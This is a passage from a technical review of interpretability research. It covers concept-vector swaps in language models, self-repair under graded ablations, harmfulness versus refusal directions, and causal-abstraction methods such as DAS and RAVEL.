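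The result on factual questions matters most here, because it removes the evidence in that model against the swap carrying the answer itself. Nanda suggests that the output head's vector for "Paris" might be roughly its vector for "France" plus a direction for capital cities. Asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne, a model could then work out "something French" and "a capital city" in parallel and add the two, without first identifying France and then looking up its capital.

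Under this explanation, one edit could still change the capital, the language and the currency together, because all three answers would contain the same French component. But the agreement would come from how the output vocabulary is arranged, rather than from several components that each use the country to look up a different fact. Nanda doubts that this happens in Claude, where swapping the intermediate concept was clearly more effective than swapping the answer in the middle layers. For Qwen, Nanda suspects that the factual questions were too easy and included pairs, such as France and Paris, that share a component like this.

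Nanda also has reservations about the Chinese example. Words with the same meaning in two languages probably have similar vectors, so the English word "long" may directly promote the Chinese one. But Nanda has no good alternative explanation for the choice between A and B.

### The function test in three open models

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, repeated the 192 trials on three open models. One was Qwen 3.6 27B, an ordinary transformer with 64 layers. The other two reuse their layers. Ouro-2.6B runs its 48 layers four times, and Huginn-0125 repeats a block of four layers, which it ran 16 times in these experiments.

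Qwen succeeded in 80 trials and Ouro in 73, close to Sonnet's 76, while Huginn succeeded in 25. Huginn scored lower partly because it knows fewer of the answers. Without any edit, it answered 28 of the 64 questions correctly, and Ouro answered 42. Each question supplies the target answer for three trials, so Huginn could give the target answer unaided in 84 of the 192 trials and Ouro in 126. If all the successes were among those trials, the success rates on them would be 30% for Huginn and 58% for Ouro.

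The table shows the results for the two looped models by concept type and edit location. Each category had 48 trials.

| Model and edit | Countries | Months | Animals | Number words | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro, loops 2 to 4 | 33 | 16 | 24 | 0 | 73 |
| Ouro, loop 2 only | 31 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 40 |
| Ouro, loop 4 only | 30 | 12 | 6 | 0 | 48 |
| Ouro, loops 2 to 4, double strength | 10 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 14 |
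| Huginn, normal strength | 12 | 10 | 3 | 0 | 25 |
| Huginn, double strength | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Ouro's 33 successes with countries came from 12 swaps, so at least 7 of those swaps gave the right new answer to two or more questions. Swaps of number words always failed, which is consistent with the poor results in Claude. Ouro's vectors for number words have an average cosine of 0.64 with one another, which makes v(t) − v(s) small and weakens the edit. But its vectors for months overlap slightly more, at 0.67, and 16 of the month trials succeeded, so overlap cannot fully explain the failure.

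Doubling the strength of the edit helped in Sonnet but ruined the effect in both looped models, so a stronger edit does not reliably make up for a weakly present concept.

For countries, editing only loop 2 of Ouro worked nearly as well as editing three loops, but it worked much worse for animals and months. Wang and Reid found that in the failed trials, the new answer reached a median rank of 7 among all possible tokens by the end of loop 2, but by loop 4 it had dropped to 44 and the original answer ranked first again. Later loops evidently recompute the concept from the text and undo the edit. Editing loop 4 alone failed for a different reason, because the original answer was already established by then.

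This complicates the idea of a single shared variable. An edit to every loop can succeed even if each loop makes its own version of the concept, as long as all the versions lie along the vectors fitted for those loops. The same applies to the experiments on Claude, where the swap covered every position in the text and many layers. Suppose a network kept one copy of "France" where the country is named, for recalling the capital, and another at the end of the prompt, for choosing the language. If both copies lay along the J-lens vector, the swap would change both. Successful swaps are therefore better evidence that different uses read the concept in the same form than that they read it from the same place. Repeating the trials with the edit limited to one position and one layer would help separate these possibilities.

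Wang and Reid also repeated the two-step experiment, using averaged vectors for the intermediate concepts. Swaps succeeded on 47 of 90 questions in Qwen, 26 in Ouro and 5 in Huginn. Without an edit, the models answered 57, 43 and 25 correctly. The Qwen result is compatible with Nanda's, because swapping the intermediate concept can work on about half the questions even if swapping the answer works on more.

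### Naming a concept and reporting one

A model can also use a concept when it reports what it has in mind. Gurnee and colleagues told Claude that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations and asked what it noticed. When they added the J-lens vector for "lightning" to the user's message, the model reported lightning when it had to name the thought and did not produce the word before then. It named the added concept in most trials.

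In Wang and Reid's tests, success at one kind of report did not predict success at another. They asked the models to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then swapped it for another just before the answer. The new item was among Huginn's five most likely answers in 124 of 126 trials (98%), a higher rate than for either of the other models. But when the researchers added a concept that Huginn had not been thinking of and asked it to report the implanted thought, none of the 97 concepts tested reached its top 100. At the greatest strength, the added vectors still improved the median rank of the concept's word from 40,666 to 16,258.

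Ouro named the added concept as its most likely answer in 31% of cases, and Qwen never did. Wang and Reid connect this to Ouro's training, which requires the output head to read the state at the end of every loop. But they tested only one model of each type, so they cannot separate the effect of that requirement from differences in size, data and design. The two tasks also differ in more than the kind of report, because the swap replaces something the model has already computed and the added vector does not. So although Huginn's results show that an edit can control one task almost perfectly and fail completely on the other, they do not show that naming and reporting rely on different variables.

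### Countries recognised from flags

*Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, by Jiahao Huang and Jun Wang, extends the method to models that take images. The model sees a national flag and answers a question about the country, so the prompt need not name the country. In one example, the researchers replaced the concept of Ireland with that of Tunisia in Qwen3-VL-8B. Four of six answers changed to those for Tunisia, including the capital, from Dublin to Tunis, and the currency code, from EUR to TND. The internet domain and calling code did not change to Tunisia's.

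The edit was broader than the swap used on Claude. When Huang and Wang exchanged only the vectors for "Canada" and "Australia", the model named the flag as Australia's but still gave the capital as Ottawa. To change the capital to Canberra, they had to replace the state's components along up to 25 word vectors for each country, including "Canadian" and "maple" for Canada. They chose the vectors that best reconstructed the model's state, excluding the words for the answers. Sets of only five vectors per country changed nearly every capital, while sets made up of different forms of the country's name changed fewer than half.

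An edit that replaces more components can more easily carry over the answer itself. Huang and Wang took the new components from a run in which the model saw the target country's flag and answered the same question. By the later layers of that run, the model had presumably worked out "Canberra", and some of that information could lie along the chosen vectors even without the word "Canberra" among them. Taking the components from a run with a different question, such as one about the currency, would be a stricter test. Calling codes remained the hardest answers to change even with the largest sets of vectors, but copying the entire state changed every answer, so the chosen vectors left out something that the calling-code question needed.

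### Answers that survive removal

A swap tests whether changing the concept is enough to change the answer, but not whether the model needs the concept's vector. The evidence that it does is weaker. When Wang and Reid removed the component along the concept's J-lens vector, Qwen still gave 72% of its previously correct answers, Ouro 71% and Huginn 61%. Removing the component along an unrelated word's vector changed no answers, but this is a weak control, because that component is probably small and removing it changes the state much less. A control that made a change of equal norm would be more informative.

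Huang and Wang tested both questions on the same set of flags. They took the country's components from a run with the flag and inserted them into a run with only a grey image. Inserting up to 35 vectors restored the right capital in about 85% of cases. When they instead replaced the components in the flag run with those from the grey-image run, most answers stayed correct. Only 15% of cases passed both tests. Across three model families, larger models depended less on the chosen components.

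So these models probably have other ways to reach the same answers. Even if changing one vector affects several downstream uses, those uses can still rely partly on something else when the model runs normally.

### Less distinct layers in open models

Gurnee and colleagues divide Claude's layers into three stages. The J-lens readout means little in roughly the first third of the network, shows abstract concepts in a long middle stage, and switches to the next word in the last few layers. They identify the stages partly by comparing the angles among all the word vectors at one layer with those at another, which reveals distinct blocks of similar layers. They acknowledge that the change is more gradual in some models, and that sampling only 25 layers makes the boundaries look sharper than they are.

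The blocks are harder to see in open models. Nanda's team found them notably less clean in Qwen 3.6 27B, where the middle stage looked like two or three overlapping bands. Huang and Wang compared nine vision-language models and found recognisable stages in the Qwen and DeepSeek models, but in the Gemma models the vectors kept similar angles through most of the layers.

Swaps can succeed without clear stages. Editing the country changed answers to several questions in Gemma too, and using more vectors improved the results in all nine models. But when the boundaries between stages are indistinct, the researcher has to decide which layers to edit, and that choice can change the result as much as the choice of concept does. In Ouro, the number of successes was 40 or 73, depending on which layers were edited.

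## Edits that change some uses of a concept and not others

One swap could change Claude's answers about a country's capital, language and continent together, but some tasks that clearly depend on a concept do not change when researchers edit it. In the earlier calculation, each such failure lowered the odds that every use shares one variable. If the same uses fail across many inputs, the failures are also evidence about how the network divides up the concept.

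### The language of a passage

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports two experiments of this kind. In the first, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude short passages whose language was obvious but never named, and asked it to name the language, infer something from it (such as a famous author who wrote in it), continue the passage, or say whether the passage switched languages partway through. They then swapped the J-lens vectors for two languages, such as Spanish and French, at the question's tokens.

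After the swap, the model reported that a Spanish passage was in French. The author it named changed from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo, the word for "hello" from "Hola" to "Bonjour", and the currency before the euro from the peseta to the franc. But the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected when it contained a French sentence. Across eight passages, the reports and inferences followed the swap on essentially every trial, while results on the other two tasks hardly changed. The language's name appeared in the J-lens readout about equally often in all four tasks, so the readout alone would not have shown which tasks the swap would affect.

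Random failures of a weak edit are an unlikely explanation. If each task had a 0.7 chance of following the swap, as in the earlier illustration, a given task would fail on all eight passages only about once in 15,000 experiments (0.3 to the power 8). A systematic cause is more plausible, possibly the placement of the edit. The swap covered the question but not the passage, where the activations still represented Spanish. Attention heads could have used those activations directly when the model continued the text. Applying the swap to the passage as well would show whether the continuation depends on the same vectors at other positions.

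The language-switch question has a further problem, because swapping two languages removes neither. Suppose the state at the question records that the passage is mostly Spanish with some French. After the swap, it records mostly French with some Spanish, and "Yes" is still the right answer. A better test would replace Spanish with French only in the sentences around the inserted French sentence. A model that relied on the edited vectors should then answer "No".

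### The length of a line

In the second experiment, the model read text broken into lines of a fixed width. It had to continue the text, report the length of a line, or give the first letter of that length written as a word. This time the swap covered every position and exchanged each number in the forties for the corresponding number in the sixties. In one example, the reported length changed from 46 to 65 and the first letter from F to S, but the model kept breaking lines at the same width. The results were similar across eleven passages.

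This edit probably did very little while the model was continuing the text, because swapping two readings near zero barely changes the state. Number words were almost absent from the J-lens readout in that task, whereas they appeared at 20 positions when the model had to report the length in the example. The unchanged line breaks therefore don't show that a strong signal for "sixty-six" would have no effect on them. The near absence of number words is better evidence, because it suggests that the model can break lines correctly without using those vectors.

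Other work identifies what it may use instead. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied line breaks in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They found that the model adds up token lengths and represents the running character count along curves in a low-dimensional part of the activations. Different features respond to different stretches of the count, much as place cells in an animal's brain respond to different locations. *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* tests whether such a curve matters in a small transformer trained on synthetic text. Removing the subspace that held the count had no effect early in training, but once the curve had formed, it made the model less likely to predict a line break.

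So there is a good candidate for a second representation of line length, but the evidence comes from three different models. The missing experiment is to edit the curved count in a model that can also report line length, then check whether the edit changes the reported length and where the line breaks.

Gurnee and colleagues found that a word's J-lens vector and other representations of the same property can change separately without any edit to the activations. When they asked the model to imagine that some JavaScript code was written in Python, "python" rose by several standard deviations in the J-lens readout. A probe for Python code, from which they had removed the J-lens part, stayed within about one standard deviation of its usual value. By comparison, across four kinds of property, examples that really had the property moved the probe by three to six standard deviations. A sentence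 in the past tense had the reverse effect, moving the tense probe by six standard deviations while the word "past" remained far down the J-lens ranking.

### Two parts of one concept vector

Gurnee and colleagues also split the vector for a single concept into two parts and tested each. To get the vector, they recorded the activations just before the model answered "Tell me about" the concept, and subtracted the average over 100 other concepts. The first part was an approximation of this vector built from 16 J-lens vectors, and it accounted for a median of only 6–7% of the variance. The second part was the remainder, which accounted for about 93%.

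The test used the task of thinking of an item in a category and naming it. Swapping the J-lens part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder and 88% for swapping ordinary J-lens vectors. When the researchers instead added a concept and asked the model to report any implanted thought, the J-lens part worked nearly as well as the ordinary vectors. The remainder produced few reports even at several times the strength.

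As in the two-step questions described earlier, the remainder's small effect might have come from later layers writing the concept into the J-lens part. To check, the researchers repeated the edit while holding the relevant J-lens coordinates, at every position and layer, at their values from the unedited run. The effect on naming fell to zero, and the effect on reporting fell nearly to zero.

The 59% and 5% figures overstate how unequal the two parts' effects are in normal operation, because the researchers scaled every edit to the same size. The J-lens part holds 6.5% of the variance, so before scaling it is only about a quarter as long as the remainder. The comparison therefore measures how much each part affects naming per unit of length. The task also favours the J-lens part, since its vectors were built to capture the naming of words. The experiment lacks a use that the remainder controls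 and the J-lens part does not.

Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, report a split of this opposite kind. They studied how models respond to answers from outside sources, such as a calculator that gives 137 for 4 × 28 + 15 (the correct answer is 127). Models often adopted an outside answer that they rejected when asked to check it. On logic problems, they adopted 93–100% of the answers they had correctly rejected. In a Llama model, the J-lens part of the activations contributed nothing to the decision to adopt an outside answer, and the rest of the activations accounted for the whole effect. The same separation appeared in a Qwen model.

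Neuropsychologists call the full pattern a double dissociation, in which one intervention changes the first task but not the second and another does the reverse. This is stronger evidence than either result alone, because an edit that is too weak or a task that is hard to change cannot explain both. But the two results here come from different models and concern different information. Showing a double dissociation within one model would require making both edits to the same concept.

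### Judging a request harmful and refusing it

Sometimes two variables look like one because researchers have measured only one behaviour. Chat models refuse harmful requests, and earlier work had often assumed that a direction associated with refusal also represented harmfulness. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that activations at the end of a user's request cluster by whether the request is harmful, while activations a little later, at the end of the full prompt, cluster by whether the model will refuse. The groupings differ for harmless requests that the model refuses and harmful ones that it accepts.

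Steering along either the harmfulness or the refusal direction could make a model refuse a harmless request, so Zhao and colleagues could not distinguish the directions by counting refusals. They therefore added a question asking whether the request could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". For harmless requests, steering towards harmfulness changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering towards refusal generally left it at "No".

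The unchanged "No" is weaker evidence than the change to "Certainly". A reader commenting on a forum post of the same name, *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, pointed out that answering "No" to the added question is not a refusal. The researchers replied that the refusal direction seems mostly to elicit words associated with refusing, and "No" may be one of them. An unchanged "No" could therefore mean that the model's judgement had not changed, or that the edit directly raised the probability of the word "No". The change to "Certainly" is harder to attribute to a direct push towards refusal. Asking the question again with the meanings of the two answers reversed would remove the ambiguity.

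The directions are similarly distinct in GPT-OSS, a newer open model from OpenAI, where *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a cosine of only 0.16 between harmfulness and refusal. But nearly perpendicular steering vectors can still change the same variable, so the answer to the second question is better evidence than the angle.

### Four reasons for a missing effect

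When an edit fails to change a use, that use may not take the edited variable as input. Three other explanations could also account for the failure, and each needs a different test.

| Possible reason | Test |
|---|---|
| The edit was too weak | Confirm that the edit changed the state as intended on these prompts, and that it works on a use known to respond |
| The use reads another copy | Find the other copy, then edit it alone and together with the first |
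| Other components compensate | Vary the edit in small steps and measure each component's response |
| The use does not read the variable | Look for an effect after ruling out the other three, and check whether the weights connect the two |

The first test has to use the right prompts. In the line-length experiment, the swap worked when the model reported a length, but it may have been too weak when the model continued the text. Setting the reading for "sixty-six" to the level it reaches during a report would make the edits in the two tasks comparable.

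*A Bag of Concepts?* (2026) uses checks of this kind in searching the J-lens vectors for information about roles, such as who did something and who it happened to. The study distinguishes a real absence of that information from a failure to find it because the direction was poorly estimated, the J-lens was at fault, or one model was unusual. It also includes positive controls, edits that should produce an effect if the method works. The results suggest that the lens detects the role information that appears in the model's reports, but not the internal links between each participant and its role.

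### Self-repair as a response to the size of an edit

Compensation is the hardest of the four to test for because it can hide an effect inside the network. Researchers call it self-repair when other components seem to take over part of a function lost to an ablation, as the backup heads described earlier do. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) asked whether such components switch on after the ablation or were already active before it.

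They used pairs of statements that differed in one fact, so that one was true and the other false, and four models had to judge each statement. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53–57% of the effect on the verdict. The researchers set such a neuron to values between its activation a on one statement and its activation a′ on the other:

a(λ) = ((1 + λ)/2)a + ((1 − λ)/2)a′

A dose λ of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the difference between the statements, and −1 gives the neuron its value for the opposite statement. At each dose, the researchers measured how much a later component contributed to the correct verdict. A component that switches on only after damage should stay at its usual level until the dose passes some threshold. One that always responds in proportion to the neuron should follow a straight line:

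contribution(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is the part that does not depend on the neuron, and γ is the component's response per unit of dose.

Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. The slope was negative in 52 of them, which Ahmad and colleagues call counterweights because they counteracted the neuron even in the unedited model. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 also predicted the responses at ½ and −½, with R² between 0.65 and 0.91. This is stronger evidence against an abrupt switch than against a gentle curve. Earlier work had partly attributed self-repair to the final normalisation step, which rescales the activations, but that step explained at most 4.5% of the change here.

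Suppose that at dose λ a neuron adds 6λ to the score for the right verdict and a counterweight adds −2λ, for a total of 4λ. Reducing λ from 1 to 0 removes the neuron's signal and lowers the score by 4, although the neuron was contributing 6. The difference of 2 arises because the counterweight no longer has a signal to oppose, but it looks like repair. If the counterweight had a slope of −6, the total would be zero at every dose, and the edit would never change the final answer even though both components read the variable. Varying the dose would not reveal this unless the researcher also measured each component separately.

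Ordinary ablations make splits hard to interpret because the researcher doesn't choose the dose. If a neuron's activation is 5 on a true statement and 3 on the matching false one, setting it to zero gives a dose of −4 on the true statement, far beyond exchanging the two values. If the activations are 5 and −5, the same ablation gives a dose of 0. Two uses tested with different prompts can therefore receive very different doses from what looks like the same edit, and this difference alone could produce a split.

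The study also illustrates the test for another copy of the variable. In models with two important neurons, editing both at a low dose changed the later components by more than the sum of the two separate effects. Ahmad and colleagues attribute the excess to signal that one neuron carries when only the other is edited. The weights also help check whether a component reads the variable. Components whose input weights aligned better with the neuron's output tended to have larger slopes, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82. This comparison captures only direct connections, so a poor match does not rule out an indirect one.

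All four models performed a single task with a one-word answer, and components might really switch on in other tasks. The researchers did find the same pattern in a well-studied GPT-2 Small circuit that works out who receives something in a sentence and is known for its backup heads. Seven of the ten heads they could test followed the straight line, and all seven were counterweights.

### One limited variable or several

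Suppose an edit still changes only some uses of a concept after a researcher has ruled out weak edits and compensation. The concept may not be a single thing in the network, or it may be a single variable with a limited set of uses. Both explanations can be right, because "the concept" may refer to something different in each. For example, Claude could not continue a passage in Spanish without some information about its language, so if the edited variable doesn't supply that information, something else must. The J-lens vector for Spanish could then be one variable with limited uses, while the language of the passage, in the everyday sense, has more than one representation.

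How those representations are related matters more than their number. They might be separate copies or form a chain in which one determines the other. For line length, we would expect different results from the two arrangements.

| Edit | If the copies are separate | If the curved count determines the number word |
|---|---|---|
| Number word | Only the reported length changes | Only the reported length changes |
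| Curved count | Only the line break changes | Both change |

Gurnee and colleagues edited only the number words, and both arrangements predict the same result for that edit. Zhao and colleagues tried both edits in their case, and the results fit a chain. Steering towards harmfulness changed both the judgement and the refusals, while steering towards refusal mostly changed only the refusals. In a chain, both uses still share the variable at the start, but a researcher who edited only the later variable would miss it.

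A model can also use the same word vector differently at different depths. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude 63 descriptions that each implied a concept without naming it, such as croissants and the Louvre for France. They then asked the model either to name the concept or to name something else in the same category. Removing the concept's J-lens vector in the later middle layers made the model less likely to say the word under both instructions. Removing it in the earlier middle layers barely affected naming, but the model gave the word it was supposed to avoid about five times as often. Removing a different concept from the same category, with an edit of the same size, had a much smaller effect. Testing only the earlier layers would have suggested that the model used the vector to avoid the word but not to name it, and testing only the later layers would have led to a different conclusion.

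Concluding that a concept is one variable with limited uses is helpful only if researchers can say in advance what the limits are. If they set the limits to match whichever uses respond to the edit, no split between uses can count as evidence against a shared variable. Gurnee and colleagues propose that the J-lens vectors serve report and flexible reasoning but not automatic processing. They acknowledge that they cannot predict whether an arbitrary task is flexible or automatic, and they suggest that independence from these vectors could define "automatic". This would make the proposal true of every task by definition.

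Their broader ablation shows how uncertain the boundary is. They removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at each position, except those for words the model was about to say. Performance on multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification and finding answers in a passage barely changed, even when the ablation covered the most layers. Performance on translation and trivia questions fell below that of a smaller Claude model, although translation might seem as automatic as continuing a text in Spanish. Simple factual recall is also hard to classify. Gurnee and colleagues list it among the tasks that don't need the vectors, yet swapping countries changed the answers in 42 of 48 trials on questions such as the capital of France. The two findings are compatible if Claude, like the open models in the removal tests, has another way to reach the answer.

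## Causal abstraction and the test of whether an alignment transfers

In causal abstraction, researchers must state the limits of a variable before they run the experiment. They write a small program that might describe the network's computation, including its intermediate steps, and use it to predict how editing any step should change the output. Then they make the corresponding edit in the network and check whether it gives the predicted output.

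### From a causal model to a score

Researchers often illustrate the idea with a task they call hierarchical equality. The input is four items, and the right answer is "true" if both the first pair and the second pair match, or if neither does:

y = ((x₁ = x₂) = (x₃ = x₄))

One candidate program, or causal model, has two intermediate variables. L records whether the first pair matches, R records whether the second pair matches, and the output is "true" when L and R agree. Another candidate computes only L as a separate step and does everything else at once. Both give the right answer on every input, so we can't tell from the network's ordinary answers which describes it better.

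An alignment pairs each variable in the causal model with a part of the network, such as some neurons or a subspace of one layer. To test the alignment of a variable L, the researcher copies its part's activations from a run on a source input into a run on a base input. The same exchange in the causal model gives the predicted output.

Suppose the base input is (A, A, B, C), so L is true, R is false and the answer is "false". The source is (D, E, F, F), so L is false, R is true and the answer is again "false". If the source's L replaces the base's L, L and R are both false, and the causal model predicts "true". Neither input gives that answer by itself, so the edit can't have copied it from the source run.

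Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such exchanges in which the network and the causal model agree:

IIA = (1/n) Σ 1[ N(b; Z ← Z(s)) = M(b; X ← X(s)) ]

Here N is the network, M is the causal model, X is the variable and Z is the part of the network aligned with X. The sum runs over n pairs of a base b and a source s, and the bracket equals 1 when the two outputs are equal. An IIA of 1 for every variable means that all possible interventions have the same effect in the network and in the causal model (Méloux, Maniu and colleagues, 2025, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*).

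Lower scores are harder to interpret. If L is true for half of all inputs, base and source have the same L in about half of the pairs, and the causal model predicts no change for those pairs. An edit that did nothing would therefore score about 50%, so the unedited network's score on the same pairs is a necessary baseline.

### Learning the subspace

The directions that correspond to L are unknown at the start. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which looks for them by gradient descent. DAS leaves the network's weights alone and adjusts only the subspace, until exchanging it between inputs gives the outputs that the causal model predicts. In the one-dimensional version, the subspace is a direction a of length 1, and the edit is

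h ← h(b) + a aᵀ(h(s) − h(b))

It measures how far source and base differ along a, and moves the base state by that amount along a.

Suppose the later layers compute the score 0.6h₁ + 0.8h₂ and answer "true" if it exceeds 5. The base state (2, 1) scores 2, and the source state (4, 7) scores 8. Under the causal model, the edit should change the answer from "false" to "true".

If the search starts from a = (1, 0), the states differ by 2 along a, so the edited state is (4, 1). Its score is 3.2 and the answer is still "false". Gradient descent then rotates a to reduce this error. At a = (0.6, 0.8), the states differ by 6 along a, and the edited state is (2, 1) + 6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (5.6, 5.8). Its score is 8 and the answer is "true". The state's component along the perpendicular direction (0.8, −0.6) is 1 before and after the edit, so any other information stored there is preserved.

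Many directions would work for this one pair, so researchers train on a large number of pairs and compute IIA on others.

Geiger and colleagues found perfect alignments for two relations, equality and lexical entailment (whether one word implies another, as "dog" implies "animal"). They also found that the entailment subspace split into parts that identified the individual words, while the equality subspace did not split into its two items. The perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) for entailment was therefore compatible with a network that stored the two words and worked out the relation later, which makes swapping that subspace a multi-variable edit.

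### Subspaces that work through a dormant pathway

In the example, an edit along a changes the score by

(a·w)(a·d), with d = h(s) − h(b)

where w = (0.6, 0.8) holds the weights that the later layers apply. Training can raise this product with a direction that is partly along w and partly along d, even if w and d have nothing to do with each other.

Suppose w = (0, 1) and d = (2, 0), so the later layers use only the second number and the inputs differ only in the first. Copying the entire source state into the base run would leave the score unchanged. But with a = (0.71, 0.71), the edit adds (1, 1) to the state and raises the score by 1. The edit turns a difference that the later layers ignore into a change in the second number, which neither input affects.

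Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe an interpretability illusion in which an edit changes the output as if the concept had changed, but does so by activating a dormant pathway. They found examples in factual recall and in indirect object identification, the task of working out who receives something in a sentence. In the latter, patching one direction in an MLP layer strongly affected the predicted names, while patching the whole layer did not. They also connect the illusion to a common method of editing facts in a model's weights, which would explain why researchers could edit facts in places where other methods had not located those facts.

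In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue that intuitive and desirable explanations can also meet the technical definition of an illusion. They attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their subspaces.

The DAS example shows that the line is hard to draw. With w = (0.6, 0.8) and d = (2, 6), the direction with the largest effect is about (0.46, 0.89), which lies between w and d. It changes the score by 6.16, compared with 6 for copying the whole state. Part of this direction is irrelevant to the later layers, yet nearly all of its effect reflects a real difference between the inputs. In the dormant case, the effects were 1 for the subspace and 0 for the whole state. Comparing a subspace patch with a whole-state patch is therefore a useful check, although a whole-state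 patch can also have no effect because its changes cancel out.

The two sides disagree less than the word "illusion" suggests. Makelov and colleagues never concluded that subspace patching is unfit for interpretability, and the abstract of their 2024 version attributes the problem to "naïve approaches". Atticus Geiger, who helped develop DAS and co-wrote the reply, is a co-author of that version. If a direction produces one answer through a dormant pathway, there is no particular reason to expect it to produce the right answers to other questions about the concept, so testing other uses helps here too.

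### Changing one attribute and leaving the others alone

A high IIA on one question can also come from an edit that replaces far more than the intended variable. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark to detect this. The benchmark covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, each with at least four attributes. The attributes for its 3,552 cities are country, continent, language, time zone, latitude and longitude.

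Suppose that a researcher has found a subspace that may hold a city's continent. The source text is "Tokyo is a large city", which asks for no attribute, and the base prompts are about Paris. After the exchange, the model should place Paris in Asia but still say that people there speak French. RAVEL scores the two requirements separately:

- **Cause** is the share of prompts about the target attribute for which the answer changes to the source entity's value.
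- **Iso** (for isolation) is the share of prompts about the other attributes for which the original answer stays, averaged over those attributes.

The overall score is the average of the Cause and Iso scores. It is easy to do well on either one alone. Replacing everything the model stores about Paris could give a perfect Cause score, and leaving the model unedited gives a perfect Iso score. Only an edit that passes both tests is evidence that the subspace holds the target attribute in particular. The Iso score would also detect side effects like those of the autoencoder features, which changed several unrelated properties when steered.

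Huang and colleagues proposed multi-task DAS (MDAS) to improve both scores. It adds a penalty to the training objective whenever an edit changes one of the other attributes. The table gives their 2024 results for Llama 2-7B, in percent, on entities and on prompt wordings held out from training.

| Method | New entities | New wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing the full representation | 40.5 | 39.5 |
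| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| MDAS | 60.1 | 65.6 |

These figures are less impressive than they look. The benchmark mostly uses questions that the model answers correctly, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0 on Cause and 100 on Iso, for an average of 50. The autoencoder scored slightly below that average, and MDAS scored 10 to 16 points above it.

Huang and colleagues point out that a method may score low because the model does not store two attributes separately, which would itself be informative. Suppose a model derives the continent from the country. Changing Paris's country to Japan should then also change its continent to Asia, but Iso would count the second change as an error. In the swaps of France for China, the same kind of change counted as a success because the hypothesis was that all the answers depend on one country variable. Whether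 an answer should change depends on the causal model, so researchers need to write that model down first.

MDAS is still far from isolating some attributes. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, used it to find a subspace for the language attribute of cities in the newer Llama-3.1-8B. On new data, the subspace's IIA was only 14.3%.

### Finding the inputs on which an abstraction holds

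Li and colleagues propose a way to find out what produces such a score. They take inputs that the model answers correctly and perform the interchange on every pair, in both directions. They connect two inputs if both exchanges give the predicted output, then search for large groups in which at least 98% of the pairs are connected. Finally, they train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to.

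They first tried this on GPT-2 Small, which they had fine-tuned to evaluate a logical formula:

answer = (p and q) or r

Each of p, q and r compares two tokens in the input and is true half the time. The researchers began with a causal model with only one variable, the final answer. Using DAS, they found a direction for this variable at an intermediate layer, with an IIA of about 78%.

The difference between the two groups explained the figure. "p and q" was always false in one and always true in the other. Exchanges worked well within each group and poorly between them, as one would expect if the direction held only r. An edit that transferred only r would fail when r is false in the source and the two inputs differ on "p and q". That happens in 1/2 × 3/8 = 3/16 of random pairs, which gives an IIA of 81%, close to the measured value.

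Li and colleagues then added "p and q" to the causal model as a variable and repeated the procedure, which separated p from q. The result also distinguishes the formula from "(p or r) and (q or r)", which gives the same answers by different steps.

For the language of cities, the method found one group of English-speaking cities and one of Spanish-speaking cities, each with an IIA of about 98%. These scores are poor evidence that the subspace holds the language, because when base and source have the same language, the causal model predicts no change, and an edit that did nothing would also score close to 100%. Exchanges between cities with different languages are a better test, and they mostly failed.

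A third experiment gives better evidence of a limited abstraction. Gemma-2-2B-Instruct read ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and then answered a question about one of them. The hypothesis was that the model finds the answer by using the relevant statement's position in the list. Exchanges mostly succeeded when that statement was one of the first three or the last, and failed when it was in the middle. The successful group includes several positions, so the predicted answers do change.

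Selecting the inputs on which a hypothesis works could easily become a way to discard its failures. The classifier guards against this because it has to predict which new inputs the hypothesis will work on. A rule based on position alone selected inputs with an IIA of 90%, and a rule based on autoencoder features reached 98%. The position rule is more useful for testing the hypothesis because anyone can apply it to a new prompt without looking at the model's activations.

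### Maps flexible enough to fit any network

DAS looks for a variable in a linear subspace, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the alignment can take any form. They apply an invertible function φ to the activations, exchange some of the resulting numbers, and convert back:

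h ← φ⁻¹( φ(h(b)) with the numbers for X taken from φ(h(s)) )

In linear DAS, φ is a rotation or reflection. Sutter and colleagues prove that if φ can be any invertible function, any algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with any network that performs the task. The main conditions are that different inputs never produce identical activations in any layer, and that for each possible output, every layer has some setting that produces it. Both conditions hold approximately in real language models.

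The proof depends on a map φ with complete information about the network and its inputs. The map can treat each state as a label for the input that produced it, look up the answer the algorithm requires, and supply a state that leads to that answer. Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting. Because the map computes the algorithm, the network only has to keep its inputs distinguishable.

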